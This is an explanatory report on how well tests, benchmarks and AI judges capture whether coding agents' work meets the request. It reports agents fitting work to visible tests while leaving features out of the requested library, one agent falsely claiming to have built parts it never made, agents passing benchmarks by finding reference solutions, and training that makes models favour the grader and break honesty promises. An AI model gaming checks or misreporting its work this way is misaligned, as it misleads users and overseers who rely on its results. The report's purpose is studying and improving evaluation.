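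Agent-written code can also need fixing after it is merged. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) followed 6,774 merged agent pull requests and found that the odds of a later fix were 1.62 times those for human pull requests in the same projects. If 10 in 100 human changes needed a fix, about 15 in 100 agent changes would. At the time of merging, little distinguished the changes that would need fixing from the rest. Agents also wrote most of the fixes, so the extra work for people may be smaller than the ratio suggests.

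The mistakes can be basic. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) measured 30 merged changes in which agents were supposed to make software faster. Only 18 delivered the improvement, and nine made no significant difference or made the software slower. Of the 30 changes, 28 included tests, but in 17 cases the tests also passed on the old code, so they gave maintainers no evidence that the change had worked.

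### Tests that reject good work

Tests can be too strict as well as too lenient. OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six software engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious faults in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, or about 82 problems. Because OpenAI selected problems that o3 had trouble solving, that rate can't be applied to the whole benchmark. But even if all the other problems are sound, these 82 make up 16% of the full 500.

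In one faulty problem, the issue was a request to make a tool read a certain kind of information from Python programs. The human programmer had written a function called `get_annotation` to do this, and the tests tried to load it by name. That name wasn't in the issue, so an agent could solve the problem and still fail the tests. In another problem, the human fix dealt with three issues and its tests covered all three, but the agent saw only one of the issues.

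OpenAI also found that models had learned some of the answers in training. The tests for one task required a setting called `edit_only`, which the request did not clearly ask for. GPT-5.2 recalled from the software's release notes that a later version had introduced the setting. A model that has memorised the reference solution can pass an unfair test that a better programmer would fail.

For these reasons, OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. It later audited that benchmark too, and estimated in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* that about 30% of the 731 public tasks were broken. An automated filter first flagged 286 tasks. AI agents investigated these and a researcher made the final decision, identifying 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the public tasks. Five software engineers also reviewed each flagged task, and their review identified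 249, or 34.1%. Neither count includes broken tasks that the filter missed.

The audit found four main faults, which lead to different errors.

| Fault | What goes wrong | Type of error |
|---|---|---|
| Low-coverage tests | An incomplete change passes because the tests don't check the whole feature | False acceptance |
| Overly strict tests | A working change fails because it differs from the reference solution in a detail nobody specified | False rejection |
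| Underspecified prompt | The hidden tests enforce a requirement that the request omits and the agent can't reasonably infer | Badly stated request |
| Misleading prompt | The request points to the wrong behaviour or contradicts the tests | Badly stated request |

A badly stated request usually causes a failed test. Loosening the test may be the wrong fix, because the original developers may have wanted the missing feature. In that case, somebody should add it to the request.

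The engineers were more likely than the AI agents to find false acceptances, where incorrect code passes the tests. They chose low-coverage tests as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents. This fault is easy to overlook because it doesn't cause any test to fail.

The best models' scores on SWE-bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that scores 80.3% must pass at least a third of the broken ones, either because the tests are too weak or because it guesses the missing requirements or has seen the answers. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation of SWE-bench Pro and called for new benchmarks written for the purpose by experienced developers.

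Adding tests can catch more wrong code but also reject correct code. *SWE-ABS* (2026) strengthens SWE-bench's tests by generating tests for parts of the code that the originals don't reach, then creating plausible but wrong changes that still pass and writing further tests to reject them. *How Much Effort Does an AI Code Reviewer Need?* (2026) used these stronger tests to label 90 agent-written changes to Django, a web framework. All 90 had passed the original tests, and 55 failed the stronger ones. But for 32 of the 55, whether the issue required what the failed test checked depends on how one reads the issue. The original tests wrongly accepted 55 changes if all 32 issues required it, and 23 if none did.

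False rejections also affect METR's result, because its main analysis assumes that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. If 16% of the problems had unfair tests, every agent failed those tests, and maintainers would have accepted that work as often as work that passed, the adjusted gap would shrink by about 9 points, from 24 to 15. These assumptions are deliberately pessimistic, and METR's own check found far fewer false rejections, so the gap is probably real. Its exact size depends on the quality of the tests.

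### Is a maintainer's approval a fair measure of intent?

Maintainers know standards that no issue mentions, and they have to maintain the code afterwards. An objection that looks stylistic can protect the project's governing intent. In an example from Lu and colleagues, the task was to send all of a program's warnings through one new function. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the function for the first line and printed the rest directly. The user would see the same text, but if somebody later changed the function to send warnings to a file, only the first line of these warnings would go there. The maintainer had made this a reason to reject the change.

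However, the maintainers in METR's study also rejected about a third of the human changes that their own projects had merged. Some of these rejections may be due to the missing automated checks or to standards that had risen over the years, but they also show that approval depends on who is reviewing and when. A single rejection is therefore weak evidence that a change fails to serve its purpose, much weaker than an average over hundreds of changes compared with a human baseline.

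Maintainers can also reject a pull request for reasons that have little to do with the code. Vanderose (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Maintainer-Identified AI Slop Pull Requests*, examined pull requests that maintainers had labelled as low-quality AI work. Most maintainers gave no reason for closing or labelling them. Others gave reasons ranging from failed builds to ideological objections and the feeling that something "looks AI to me". Maintainers who receive more pull requests than they can read may need shortcuts like this, but a researcher can't tell from the resulting decisions whether the code met anyone's need. METR avoided much of this problem by hiding who had written each change and asking for reasons.

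Reviewers can also wrongly approve work. *DoGBench* (2026), a benchmark for software documentation, includes human-written changes that projects merged despite serious defects. One told users of the build tool Pants to run a command that could not work because Pants would not recognise the address in it.

Maintainers are also only one group whose needs matter. The person who reported a bug wants it fixed and may not care whether the code follows the project's conventions, so a working fix that a maintainer rejects for its style still meets the reporter's need. Whose need should count depends on who asked for the work. One commenter on the LessWrong post merges every AI-written change to a one-person project and deals with any problems later, accepting worse code for faster progress. A pytest maintainer might reject most of those changes, but the commenter still gets what they wanted.

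## What happens when the AI system works towards the test it will be judged by?

SWE-bench hides its tests from the agent, but programmers usually let a coding agent run the project's tests, see which ones fail and try again until they all pass. This helps the agent find its mistakes, but it also shows the agent which parts of the request someone will check.

*Building to the Test* (Ma, Kereopa-Yorke and Schultz, 2026) compares what agents deliver with and without tests they can run. The researchers work at Microsoft, whose subsidiary GitHub makes Copilot CLI, the agent they studied. They ran it with Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5.

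### Eighteen attempts at one table

The agents had to rebuild a data table from Fluent UI, Microsoft's collection of ready-made parts for web pages. Users can sort the table's rows, select them, resize the columns and move between cells with the keyboard. The original works with a programming framework called React, and the agents' version had to work with another framework, Angular. The original code was the specification, so whatever it did was correct. The instructions required a library of "standalone, reusable building blocks" that other programmers could use in their own pages, and ruled out "monolithic demos".

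The researchers had 222 tests that operate a web page in a browser. A browser can't operate a library directly, so somebody has to build a demo page that uses it. The tests can check whether clicking a column heading sorts the rows, but not whether the sorting code is in the library or the demo page.

Each agent made three attempts under each of three conditions:

- **No tests.** The instructions told the agent to check its own work against the original.
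- **Tests with a warning.** The agent could run the tests and see their names and results, but not their code. The instructions said to use them "as a development aid, not as the goal".
- **Tests without the warning.** The researchers removed that phrase and some advice on how to work.

A high score doesn't show where the working code is, so Ma and colleagues also audited each product. For four features (selection, sorting, resizing and keyboard navigation), they traced whether the demo page got the feature from the library. A feature was detached if the demo used its own copy instead of the library's, or if the library had no working version.

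| Agent and condition | Tests passed, out of 222 | Detached features, out of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude, no tests | 177, 165, 189 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests with warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 0, 0 |
| Claude, tests without warning | 222, 222, 222 | 0, 1, 3 |
| GPT, no tests | 148, 166, 173 | 0, 0, 0 |
| GPT, tests with warning | 221, 222, 161 | 3, 3, 0 |
| GPT, tests without warning | 222, 221, 221 | 3, 4, 3 |

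Without the tests, both agents built real libraries that lacked between 33 and 74 of the tested behaviours. With the tests, 11 of the 12 attempts scored 221 or 222, but seven of those 11 had at least one detached feature. In one, the GPT agent put everything in a single 1,758-line file and made no library, although it listed "standalone table primitives" in its final message as something it had built.

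The attempt that scored 161 is an exception. The GPT agent had access to the tests but never ran them. It built a library in about nine minutes, and the result resembled the work from the no-test condition. This is only one attempt, but it suggests that detachment comes from working with the tests, not merely from having them.

### Switching off the library

Ma and colleagues confirmed the audit with an *ablation*, which means disabling part of a system to see what changes. They replaced the library code behind a feature with code that does nothing, left the rest of the program unchanged, and reran the tests.

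For example, one Claude attempt and one GPT attempt each produced a product that passed all 29 column-resizing tests. The researchers then disabled resizing in each product's library. Claude's product failed 12 of the tests, but GPT's still passed all 29 because its demo page was using its own copy of the resizing code.

When the researchers disabled the library's code, the score stayed the same for all 12 features where the demo ignored that code and fell for all three control features, where the demo used it. In the other eight detached features, the library had no working code to disable. An unchanged score shows that the demo doesn't need the library, but not that the library's code is bad. Some of it might work if a programmer connected it.

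### One task and two agents

The GPT agent detached features in every attempt in which it ran the tests. The Claude agent did so in two of six attempts, both without the warning. Its other four attempts were the best in the study, with a perfect score and a library that the demo actually used. Letting an agent run the tests can help a lot. With the warning, Claude produced a more complete library every time than it did without tests.

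Even these attempts lacked something the tests didn't cover. All three libraries Claude built without the tests included the file needed to publish an Angular library as a package, but none of its six attempts with the tests did. This was partly because the agent usually chose different build tools when it had the tests.

The study covers one task, with three attempts per agent and condition, and newer models have since replaced the two it used. Copilot also gives each model its own instructions, so the difference between the agents may not come from the models alone. The behaviour also varied within the task. Keyboard navigation stayed in the library in 10 of the 11 attempts that had both tests and a demo. Ma and colleagues argue that one well-controlled case can establish that a behaviour exists, but leave open how common it is.

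The no-test scores also depend on the demo page that the researchers had to write for each of those six libraries. An early version of one page supplied behaviour that the library lacked. Correcting the page lowered that library's score from 170 to 148.

### Why effort moves to the part that is checked

Suppose the agent sees that a test called "sort arrow moves to clicked column" has failed. It can write the sorting code in the library and connect the demo page to it, or write the code directly in the demo. Both make the test pass, but the second takes fewer steps. An agent that runs the tests dozens of times faces this choice repeatedly. During one attempt, the GPT agent wrote that it would "implement only the behavior the harness can observe", where the harness is the program that runs the tests.

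The economist Charles Goodhart described a similar problem in British monetary policy, where statistical relationships broke down once officials tried to use them for control. *Goodhart's law* now refers to the idea that a measure becomes less reliable when it becomes a target. The score was a fair guide to how complete the library was in the no-test attempts, but it no longer showed whether a library existed when the agents could work on the score directly.

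Ma and colleagues don't call this cheating, because the tests were fair and a proper library would have passed them all. They consider two explanations. The agent may know that the tests are only a stand-in for the request, which fits the remark about the harness, or it may not notice that it has failed to build the library, which fits the confident final messages.

### The database that stopped storing data

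The agents in the library study neglected a requirement that was in their instructions. In a case from the University of California, Berkeley, nobody had written the requirement down. Researchers asked an agent to speed up a key-value store, a simple database that saves each value under a name and returns it on request. The new version was six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it had stopped storing the values. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program calculated each one on request.

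The team first described the case in a May 2026 paper, *The Time Is Here for Just-in-Time Systems*. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) return to it and admit that they had not thought to state that a store must keep what its clients supply. They trace the failure to a *requirement gap*, between what stakeholders want and what the requirements state, and a *model gap*, between the conditions assumed in testing and those in real use.

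Closing one gap would not have closed the other. Random values in the benchmark would have defeated this trick, but a program that threw away each value after the benchmark had read it once might still have passed. The same faulty program would also have passed the tests if there had been a written requirement to store all values but the benchmark had stayed predictable.

Krentsel and colleagues also describe an *evaluation gap*, where a check fails to enforce a written requirement. The library study fits this description, since the instructions required reusable parts and no test checked for them. Adding a check for the missing requirement can in principle close an evaluation gap. Krentsel and colleagues argue that nobody can generally be certain of having closed the other two gaps.

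Formal proof doesn't prevent the problem either. Database Architects' *Next-Level Benchmarking Overfitting* (2026), a blog post, examines GenDB-V, a formally verified database system that AI agents wrote. Its developers reported that it ran a standard set of 22 queries 22 to 61 times faster than two established systems, Umbra and DuckDB. The blogger, who works on Umbra, checked this claim against the limits of the hardware. The queries read about 15 gigabytes of data, and the blogger's computer can move 54 gigabytes a second, so the reading alone takes about 280 milliseconds. Umbra finishes the whole job in about 540 milliseconds, so a program can't run 22 times faster than Umbra unless it avoids most of the reading.

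GenDB-V prepared special data structures for each query in advance. That might suit a company that runs the same 22 queries every day, but one that asks new questions would not get the speed it expected. A second version did not use these structures, but the agents had written facts about the benchmark's data generator into the program, such as that customer number *k* is always in row *k* − 1. The program checks whether these facts hold, so its answers can be correct even if a company's real data don't follow the pattern, but it would probably run more slowly on such data.

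### Does training favour the grader?

Many AI models learn to program through reinforcement learning. The model attempts a task, an automated grader scores the result, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The model could learn to do what users want or to do whatever the grader rewards. As long as both lead to the same behaviour, nobody can tell which the model has learned.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, found a way to make them disagree. The team, from OpenAI and the research organisation Apollo Research, used this procedure:

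1. Generate thousands of fictional articles, memos and other documents in which the grader prefers one coding style and users, or OpenAI's leaders, prefer another.
2. Train one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences swapped.
3. Give both copies the same programming tasks and count how often each uses the first style.

The measure is

gap = rate when the grader prefers the style − rate when the other party prefers it

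A positive gap means that the model follows the grader more than the other party. The documents have to describe both parties because a model that reads only about the grader might reasonably infer that users want the same thing. The styles were matters of taste, such as single or double quotation marks, so neither choice made the program better. Højmark and colleagues tested the method on models they had trained to please one party. On short programming tasks, the method identified the right party each time.

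They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of a training run. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions had a stronger tendency to follow the grader over both users and OpenAI's leaders. Results changed much less in comparisons that left out the grader.

In another experiment, the model could complete its task by breaking a promise of honesty to a supervisor. A late version of the model broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents said the grader rewarded completing the task, and 9% of the time when they said it rewarded honesty, a gap of 78 percentage points. For an earlier version, the rates were 40% and 24%, a gap of 16 points.

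The public did not use these versions, which came from a training run that concentrated on capabilities and included no safety training. The strength of the trend also varied between tasks. Both sets of documents had the side effect of making the earlier version break far fewer promises than usual, probably because they drew attention to honesty. The findings make it plausible that training on test results encourages agents to work for the test, but they don't show that this caused the detached libraries, and Ma and colleagues leave that question open.

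### Evidence that shortcuts are rare

*Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases* (Parikh, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Parikh gave coding agents small projects with one-line instructions. Each project had a correct solution, a shortcut that looked finished and a hidden check. Parikh tested 14 combinations of model and agent software, with 12 attempts each. Most never took the shortcut and then claimed the job was done, but OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI each did so twice.

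Twelve attempts can miss a fairly common fault, because an agent that takes the shortcut one time in five has about a 7% chance of never doing so in 12 independent attempts. But in most of the combinations the agent never took the shortcut, which is hard to explain if the behaviour is widespread.

The agents did worse when a user insisted on something that the project's own documentation contradicted. In six such exchanges, Codex went along without mentioning the contradiction every time, while Claude Code never did this. Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in three of six exchanges when run in Gemini CLI and in all six when run in another program, OpenCode, so the software around the model matters too.

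Parikh's results are compatible with those of the library study. Parikh's agents never saw the hidden check, so they could not work towards it, and the agents in the library study also didn't detach any features when they had no tests. Parikh's projects were also small, whereas Claude's library attempts with tests took between one and four hours. Shortcuts may be rare in small jobs with an unseen check and common in long jobs where the agent can run the check repeatedly.

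The newest models may also behave better. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (Luo, Luu and colleagues, 2026) looked for agents that had passed benchmark tasks improperly, often by finding the reference solution in a project's history. On SWE-bench Pro, the share of passed tasks with a confirmed violation rose from 24% for Claude Opus 4.7 to 73% for Claude Fable 5, then fell to 11% for Fable 5.1 and 0% for GPT-6 Astra. The test conditions differed between models, so the figures don't show why the share fell.

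### Keeping some tests back

An obvious remedy is to judge the work with *withheld tests*, which the agent can neither read nor run. Lorica (2026), in *One question I'd ask every team building agents*, recommends them so that an agent can't fit every solution to the grader. *Who Verifies the Builder?* (2026) proposes them as the remedy for the evaluation gap. It proposes human approval for gaps in the requirements and evidence from real use for gaps in the model of the environment.

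As at the clinic, more tests of the same kind would probably have revealed little, since the agents' own demo pages worked. A better withheld test would be a new page, written by someone else, that uses the library. The researchers wrote such pages for the no-test libraries, but each took between 1,240 and 3,392 lines of code. For the key-value store, a withheld test with unpredictable values would have taken much less work.

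Withholding every test also causes problems, since the libraries built without access to tests were incomplete. It makes sense to let the agent run some tests and keep others for the final judgement, but the reserved tests have to stay secret. Luo and colleagues found that blocking one route to a protected answer could leave another open, so they reran the task from scratch after each repair.

### Inspecting the product

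Audits can find faults that more tests of the same kind would miss. Once Ma and colleagues had decided what to look for, a short program reproduced their classification of all 48 features from the attempts with tests. Disabling a part and rerunning the tests is also simple enough for many programming teams to do. The hardware calculation for GenDB-V needed only a few figures.

But an auditor who had only the key-value store's written requirements would have had no reason to check whether it stored anything.

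### Changing the request

Better wording takes almost no effort, but the evidence that it helps is weak. The Claude agent detached features in none of its three attempts with the warning and in two of three without it. Even if the instructions made no difference, chance would put both failures in the group without the warning one time in five. The researchers changed other instructions at the same time. For the GPT agent, neither the warning nor the explicit demand for reusable parts prevented detached features in either attempt where it ran the tests.

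Writing down a requirement is still worthwhile because it gives an auditor something to check. A warning may also work better when it refers to a real test. In *There's no reason for software to be slow anymore*, the programmer Luu describes an agent that spent a month speeding up a text-search program and fitted it heavily to the benchmarks it had been given. Luu's team then warned the agent that they had withheld another benchmark, and the agent made its improvements more general. Performance on the withheld benchmark became "ok-ish", but Luu sees no particular reason to use such a program unless it beats a well-tested one on that benchmark.

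## Can AI systems judge whether work meets the request?

Ma and colleagues found the missing library parts by taking each product apart. Few people who use AI systems to produce work have time for that, so many ask another AI system to check the work. The second system might write tests based on the request, score the work against a *rubric* (a list of criteria), or compare the finished work with what the user wanted.

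### Writing tests from a request

*SpecGuardBench* (Zhong, Chen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how well coding agents write checks from a specification in ordinary language. The benchmark has 291 tasks from 13 open-source Python projects. In each task, the agent receives one requirement, the project's code and a *reference implementation*, a working version of the feature. It has to write scenarios that exercise the feature, and checks that accept any version that meets the requirement and reject any that doesn't. The agent is told to treat the requirement as the standard, because the reference implementation might be faulty.

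The researchers built the tasks from the feature descriptions in an earlier benchmark:

1. Claude Opus 5 splits a description into requirements that code can break one at a time.
2. For each requirement, it alters the original code to break that requirement and no other. It also writes scenarios in which this *violating version* behaves differently from the original.
3. The researchers discard any violating version that fails the project's own tests.
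4. GPT-5.6-sol, a model from a different company, judges three times whether the altered code really breaks that requirement alone, and the majority decides.
5. The violating version for one requirement becomes a *valid alternative* for a neighbouring one that it still meets.

Suppose a password reset link must work only once. A violating version might let people reuse a link after the server restarts. A valid alternative might let unused links last forever. This breaks a rule about expiry, but a check for single use should still accept it. Two of the researchers reviewed 50 tasks by hand and confirmed the models' decisions on 98% of them.

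Zhong and colleagues report three measures:

- *Detection* is the share of tasks in which the agent's checks reject the violating version.
- *False alarms* are the share in which the checks reject the original code or a valid alternative.
- *Faithfulness* is the share in which the checks reject the violating version and accept all the others.

They also repeated 100 of the tasks with the violating version as the reference implementation. The last two columns compare faithfulness on those 100 tasks.

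| Model | Detection | False alarms | Faithfulness | Correct reference | Faulty reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 81.8% | 23.0% | 61.9% | 65% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 65.3% | 20.6% | 50.2% | 52% | 21% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 66.7% | 26.8% | 45.0% | 52% | 28% |
| GLM-5.3 | 74.2% | 15.1% | 62.9% | 68% | 39% |

GPT-5.6-sol caught clearly more faults than GLM-5.3, but GLM-5.3 raised fewer false alarms, and its checks were faithful slightly more often.

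Trying more scenarios would not have fixed most of the failures. Zhong and colleagues replaced the agents' scenarios with ones known to expose the fault. Claude Opus 5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro still missed about three quarters of the violations they had missed before, while GPT-5.6-sol caught about two thirds of those it had missed.

The faulty reference lowered faithfulness by 19 to 31 percentage points, which suggests that the agents relied on the code to work out what the requirement meant. When their own checks rejected the reference, Claude Opus 5 and GLM-5.3 usually assumed the checks were wrong, and Claude's detection rate fell from 66% to 33%. GPT-5.6-sol and DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually assumed the code was wrong. They caught nearly as many violations as before, but their checks enforced conditions that weren't in the requirement and rejected the correct original code much more often.

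Someone who asks an agent to test code it has just written is in a similar position, since nobody yet knows whether the code is right. Asking for the checks before any code exists, as the developer with the password reset did, may help, but Zhong and colleagues did not try this.

The faithfulness figures are upper limits, because the researchers could try only some of the versions that meet or break each requirement. But the faults were unusually hard to catch, since each had already passed the project's tests. GPT-5.6-sol may have had an advantage, because the benchmark kept only faults that this model had recognised.

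### Scoring work against a rubric

The best models are about as good as people at deciding whether a piece of work meets a clear criterion. In *Can LLM-as-a-Judge Reliably Verify Rubrics in Agentic Scenarios?*, Peng, Qi and colleagues (2026) gave 18 models 2,458 yes-or-no questions, each about one criterion and one piece of AI work. They averaged how often a model said yes when the work met the criterion and how often it said no when the work didn't, so a model that always said yes would score 50%. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 94.7% on research reports, compared with 94.5% for people, and GPT-5.4 scored 89.4% on records of coding agents at work, compared with 90.5% for people.

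These judges had an easier job than most assessors because Peng and colleagues had removed ambiguous criteria. The judges still accepted partial evidence or added requirements. In one example, an assistant had to keep its instructions hidden. It rightly refused to reveal a secret key, but cited the hidden instruction as the reason. The judge passed the response because it had protected the key, even though it had disclosed the instruction.

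How people question an AI judge also affects its accuracy. In Peng and colleagues' tests on coding work, every model became less accurate when it had to check four or five criteria at once. Asking the same question three to five times and taking the majority answer helped, but further repetition added little, since it can't correct a mistake that the judge makes every time.

Researchers often report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which allows for chance:

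κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark for designing software specifications, a single model judgement agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, about as often as two human reviewers agreed with each other (89.6%). The two reviewers' kappa was 0.75, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. This implies that they would have agreed on about 58% of criteria by chance. *PRBench* (2025) also found that models agreed with experts about as well as experts agreed with each other when grading professional tasks with expert-written rubrics.

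AI models agree less with people when the criteria are more subjective. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models' judgments with those of three people on the same answers. On a rubric with verifiable criteria, agreement between models and people was 88% as high as agreement among the people. On two rubrics that were more subjective, it was 58% and 66% as high.

A judge can also rank AI systems well without being reliable on individual pieces of work. In *LH-Bench* (2026), an expert made 135 comparisons between web pages that agents had built from designs. The expert and the model judges agreed on the main difference in the overall ranking, but their agreement on single pages was barely above chance (kappa = 0.08). These judges could help a company choose an agent, but not decide whether to accept a particular page.

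An AI judge's reliability can also depend on who wrote the work. *BenGER* (2026) tested whether an AI judge could replace a human reviewer of answers to German legal problems. GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI systems. A good result on human work is therefore not enough to justify using a judge on AI work.

### Who should write the rubric?

People write much better rubrics than models do, at least for hard cases. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,147 difficult pairs of responses, including some where the worse response was longer, better formatted or more confident. Each judge had to pick the better response with no rubric, with a rubric it wrote itself, and with one written by people who had seen only the request.

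| Judge | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

Guessing would score 50%. All seven judges in this comparison scored 22 to 28 percentage points higher with human rubrics than with their own. Generating more rubrics or revising them repeatedly did not close the gap.

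In one pair, the user wanted a program to translate every database query from one language to another, which wasn't realistic. The human rubric required the response to admit this. The model's rubric instead included checks for particular programming tools, so the judge rejected an honest partial solution and accepted a program that falsely claimed to handle everything. Another user asked what 120,000 would grow to in 30 years, without giving an interest rate. The judge using the model's rubric preferred a response that assumed 3% over one that asked for the rate. Training models with such rubrics would reward them for guessing.

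A poor rubric can be worse than none. According to a survey, *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), carelessly generated rubrics reduced GPT-4o's accuracy on another benchmark from 55.6% to 42.9%. *RubricRAG* (2026) found that models write better rubrics when they can see examples for similar requests, but their rubrics are still not as good as those people write.

There is less evidence about rubrics that users write for themselves. *iRULER* (2026) describes a tool that lets writers define their own criteria. Two expert English tutors scored 96 essays to check the model's scores, but this comparison doesn't show whether a user's rubric and an expert's would lead to different verdicts.

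Even a good list of criteria may not settle which work is better. Suppose one version of a password reset has single-use links and a confusing page, while another has reusable links and a clear page. A rubric with one criterion for security and one for clarity gives each version one pass, so the verdict depends on how much each criterion matters. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) found that some judges invented a rule that the response with more passes wins. Zhang and colleagues saw a judge apply this rule even though both responses had failed an essential requirement. Users should therefore mark essential criteria and say how to resolve conflicts.

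Rewriting a rubric until several judges agree doesn't solve this problem. In *Agreement Without Alignment*, Han and Kim (2026) had Claude Opus 5.5 clarify the criteria on which five judges disagreed most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with experts did not detectably change. On medical conversations and general chat, neither kind of agreement improved by the amount Han and Kim had set in advance.

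### Reviewing finished work

A reviewer without a rubric has to work out the criteria from the request. In *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, Jin and Chen (2026) gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks, each with a correct and a faulty program, and asked whether the code met the requirement. On MBPP, one of the three collections of tasks, GPT-4o rejected 35.9% of the correct programs when it answered only yes or no. When it also had to explain any rejection and repair the code, it rejected 87.9%. It accepted fewer faulty programs with the longer instructions, but it hadn't accepted many with the shorter ones.

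In nearly half of their explanations for these rejections, the models claimed a logic error that wasn't there, and in 14% they cited a requirement nobody had stated. A few rejections may have been reasonable, since HumanEval, another of the collections, includes ambiguous requests such as "remove duplicates". The models were also much older than today's best. Still, the experiment suggests that a reviewer should first judge whether the work has any faults before being asked to find and repair them. An earlier study of the same problem, *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications* (2025), reduced false rejections by having the model list what the request required and then check each item.

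*WebDevJudge* (2025) found that model judges rejected web pages that met a requirement in an unexpected but equivalent way. Agents that clicked through the pages sometimes reported a feature as missing when they had only failed to use it.

*From Code Review to Code Critique* (Maddila, Rashik and colleagues, 2026) describes ARCTIC, a system Meta built to compare a finished code change with the developer's purpose. One model infers the purpose from the developer's conversation with the coding agent and related documents, without seeing the code. A second model, which doesn't see the conversation, describes what the code does. A third compares the two descriptions and scores the *drift* between them from 0 to 100, counting unmet goals and harmful extra changes.

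The system sorted 118 changes into five categories of drift and chose the same category as a human annotator 64.4% of the time. Most of its mistakes were off by only one category. When it reported perfect alignment, the annotator agreed 95% of the time. It was much worse at separating moderate drift from significant drift, a distinction reviewers often need help with.

Keeping the two descriptions separate prevents the code from influencing the system's account of the purpose. But the comparison can still miss a standard that the request doesn't state, such as that a password reset link should work only once. "Add a password reset" matches "adds a password reset by email" even if the link works twice.

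ARCTIC also marks the parts of a change that most need human attention. On changes with known problems, its comments covered only 9.7% of the issues human reviewers had raised, compared with 3.3% for Meta's earlier AI reviewer. The earlier reviewer often commented on the wrong things. Security accounted for 2% of its comments, compared with 19% of human comments, and best practices accounted for 31%, compared with 7% of human comments.

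### When the author and the judge share a mistake

Suppose a coding agent misunderstands 20 requests out of 100. A judge approves 90% of the work that meets the request, or 72 of the other 80 pieces. If the judge catches 80% of the misunderstandings, it lets 4 through, so 4 of the 76 approved pieces are wrong, or about 5%. But if the judge tends to misread the same requests as the agent and catches only 20% of the misunderstandings, it lets 16 through. Then 16 of the 88 approved pieces are wrong, or about 18%, only slightly less than the 20% before checking.

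That judge might still have caught 80% of the faults in a trial on other authors' work, but here its approval is weak evidence, like the clinic's passed tests. A second judge that tends to miss the same faults would also approve most of those 16 pieces.

Different models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) studied 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong answers each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so not all of this overlap comes from how companies build their models. But the overlap was greater between models from the same company, and between more accurate models even when they came from different companies.

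*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found that judges also gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after allowing for accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model judged 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a Llama model's, although the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test (51% to 41%).

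Peng and colleagues' results are more encouraging. Their three leading judges shared only 16% of their errors on research reports and 21% on coding work. If this means the percentage of errors made by either judge in a pair that were made by both, independent judges with similar accuracy would have shared about 4% and 7%. Using several judges would therefore catch more mistakes than using one, but fewer than if their errors were independent.

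An AI judge can be consistent without being accurate. *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026) reports a judge that agreed with itself 98.2% of the time but with the benchmark's own scoring only 56.2% of the time. The benchmark's scoring may also contain errors, but repeating the judge's test would never have revealed the disagreement.

An AI judge from another company may help, but it can help more to give the judge different information, such as the patient records that would have revealed the clinic's landlines.

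### How the Claude Code team checks its work

Anthropic's Claude Code team has AI write and review about 90% of its code. Osmani (2026), in *How the Claude Code team thinks about verification*, recommends three kinds of tests that run the software:

- *End-to-end tests* use the whole application as a customer would. For a password reset, a test could request the email, open the link, choose a password and log in.
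- *Property tests* start from a rule that must always hold, such as "no link works twice". A tool then generates thousands of inputs to try to break it.
- *Differential tests* run an old system and its replacement on the same inputs and compare the results. Osmani suggests keeping a list of approved changes for cases where the new system should behave differently.

If a team can have only one kind of test, Osmani prefers end-to-end tests because they are hard to fool. *Agentic Verification* (Osmani, 2026) explains that a test of one isolated part can pass because the agent and the test "share a misunderstanding". But an end-to-end test covers only the steps that somebody thought to include. The test above would pass even if the link were reusable. The browser tests in Ma and colleagues' study also used a page as a customer would, and one agent passed all 222 without building the library.

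Property tests help because the agent doesn't choose the inputs. However, it may still choose the rule, and the SpecGuardBench results show how often agents get rules wrong. Differential tests avoid that problem when a trusted old system exists, but they can't detect a fault that both systems share.

Osmani also reports that a separate AI grader with a rubric improved success at generating structured files by up to 10 percentage points in internal tests. That figure comes from Anthropic's description of its own product and gives only the best result. The article is a useful account of one team's thinking, but it doesn't establish how often the team's code serves its users.

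### The case for AI review

AI judgements are cheap. Han and Kim paid about $237 for 129,770 of them, or less than a fifth of a cent each. In Peng and colleagues' study, people took about 500 hours to label 2,458 criteria, or about 12 minutes each, including a second opinion and time to settle disagreements. A company can therefore afford to have AI check every piece of work against every criterion, which it could rarely do with people.

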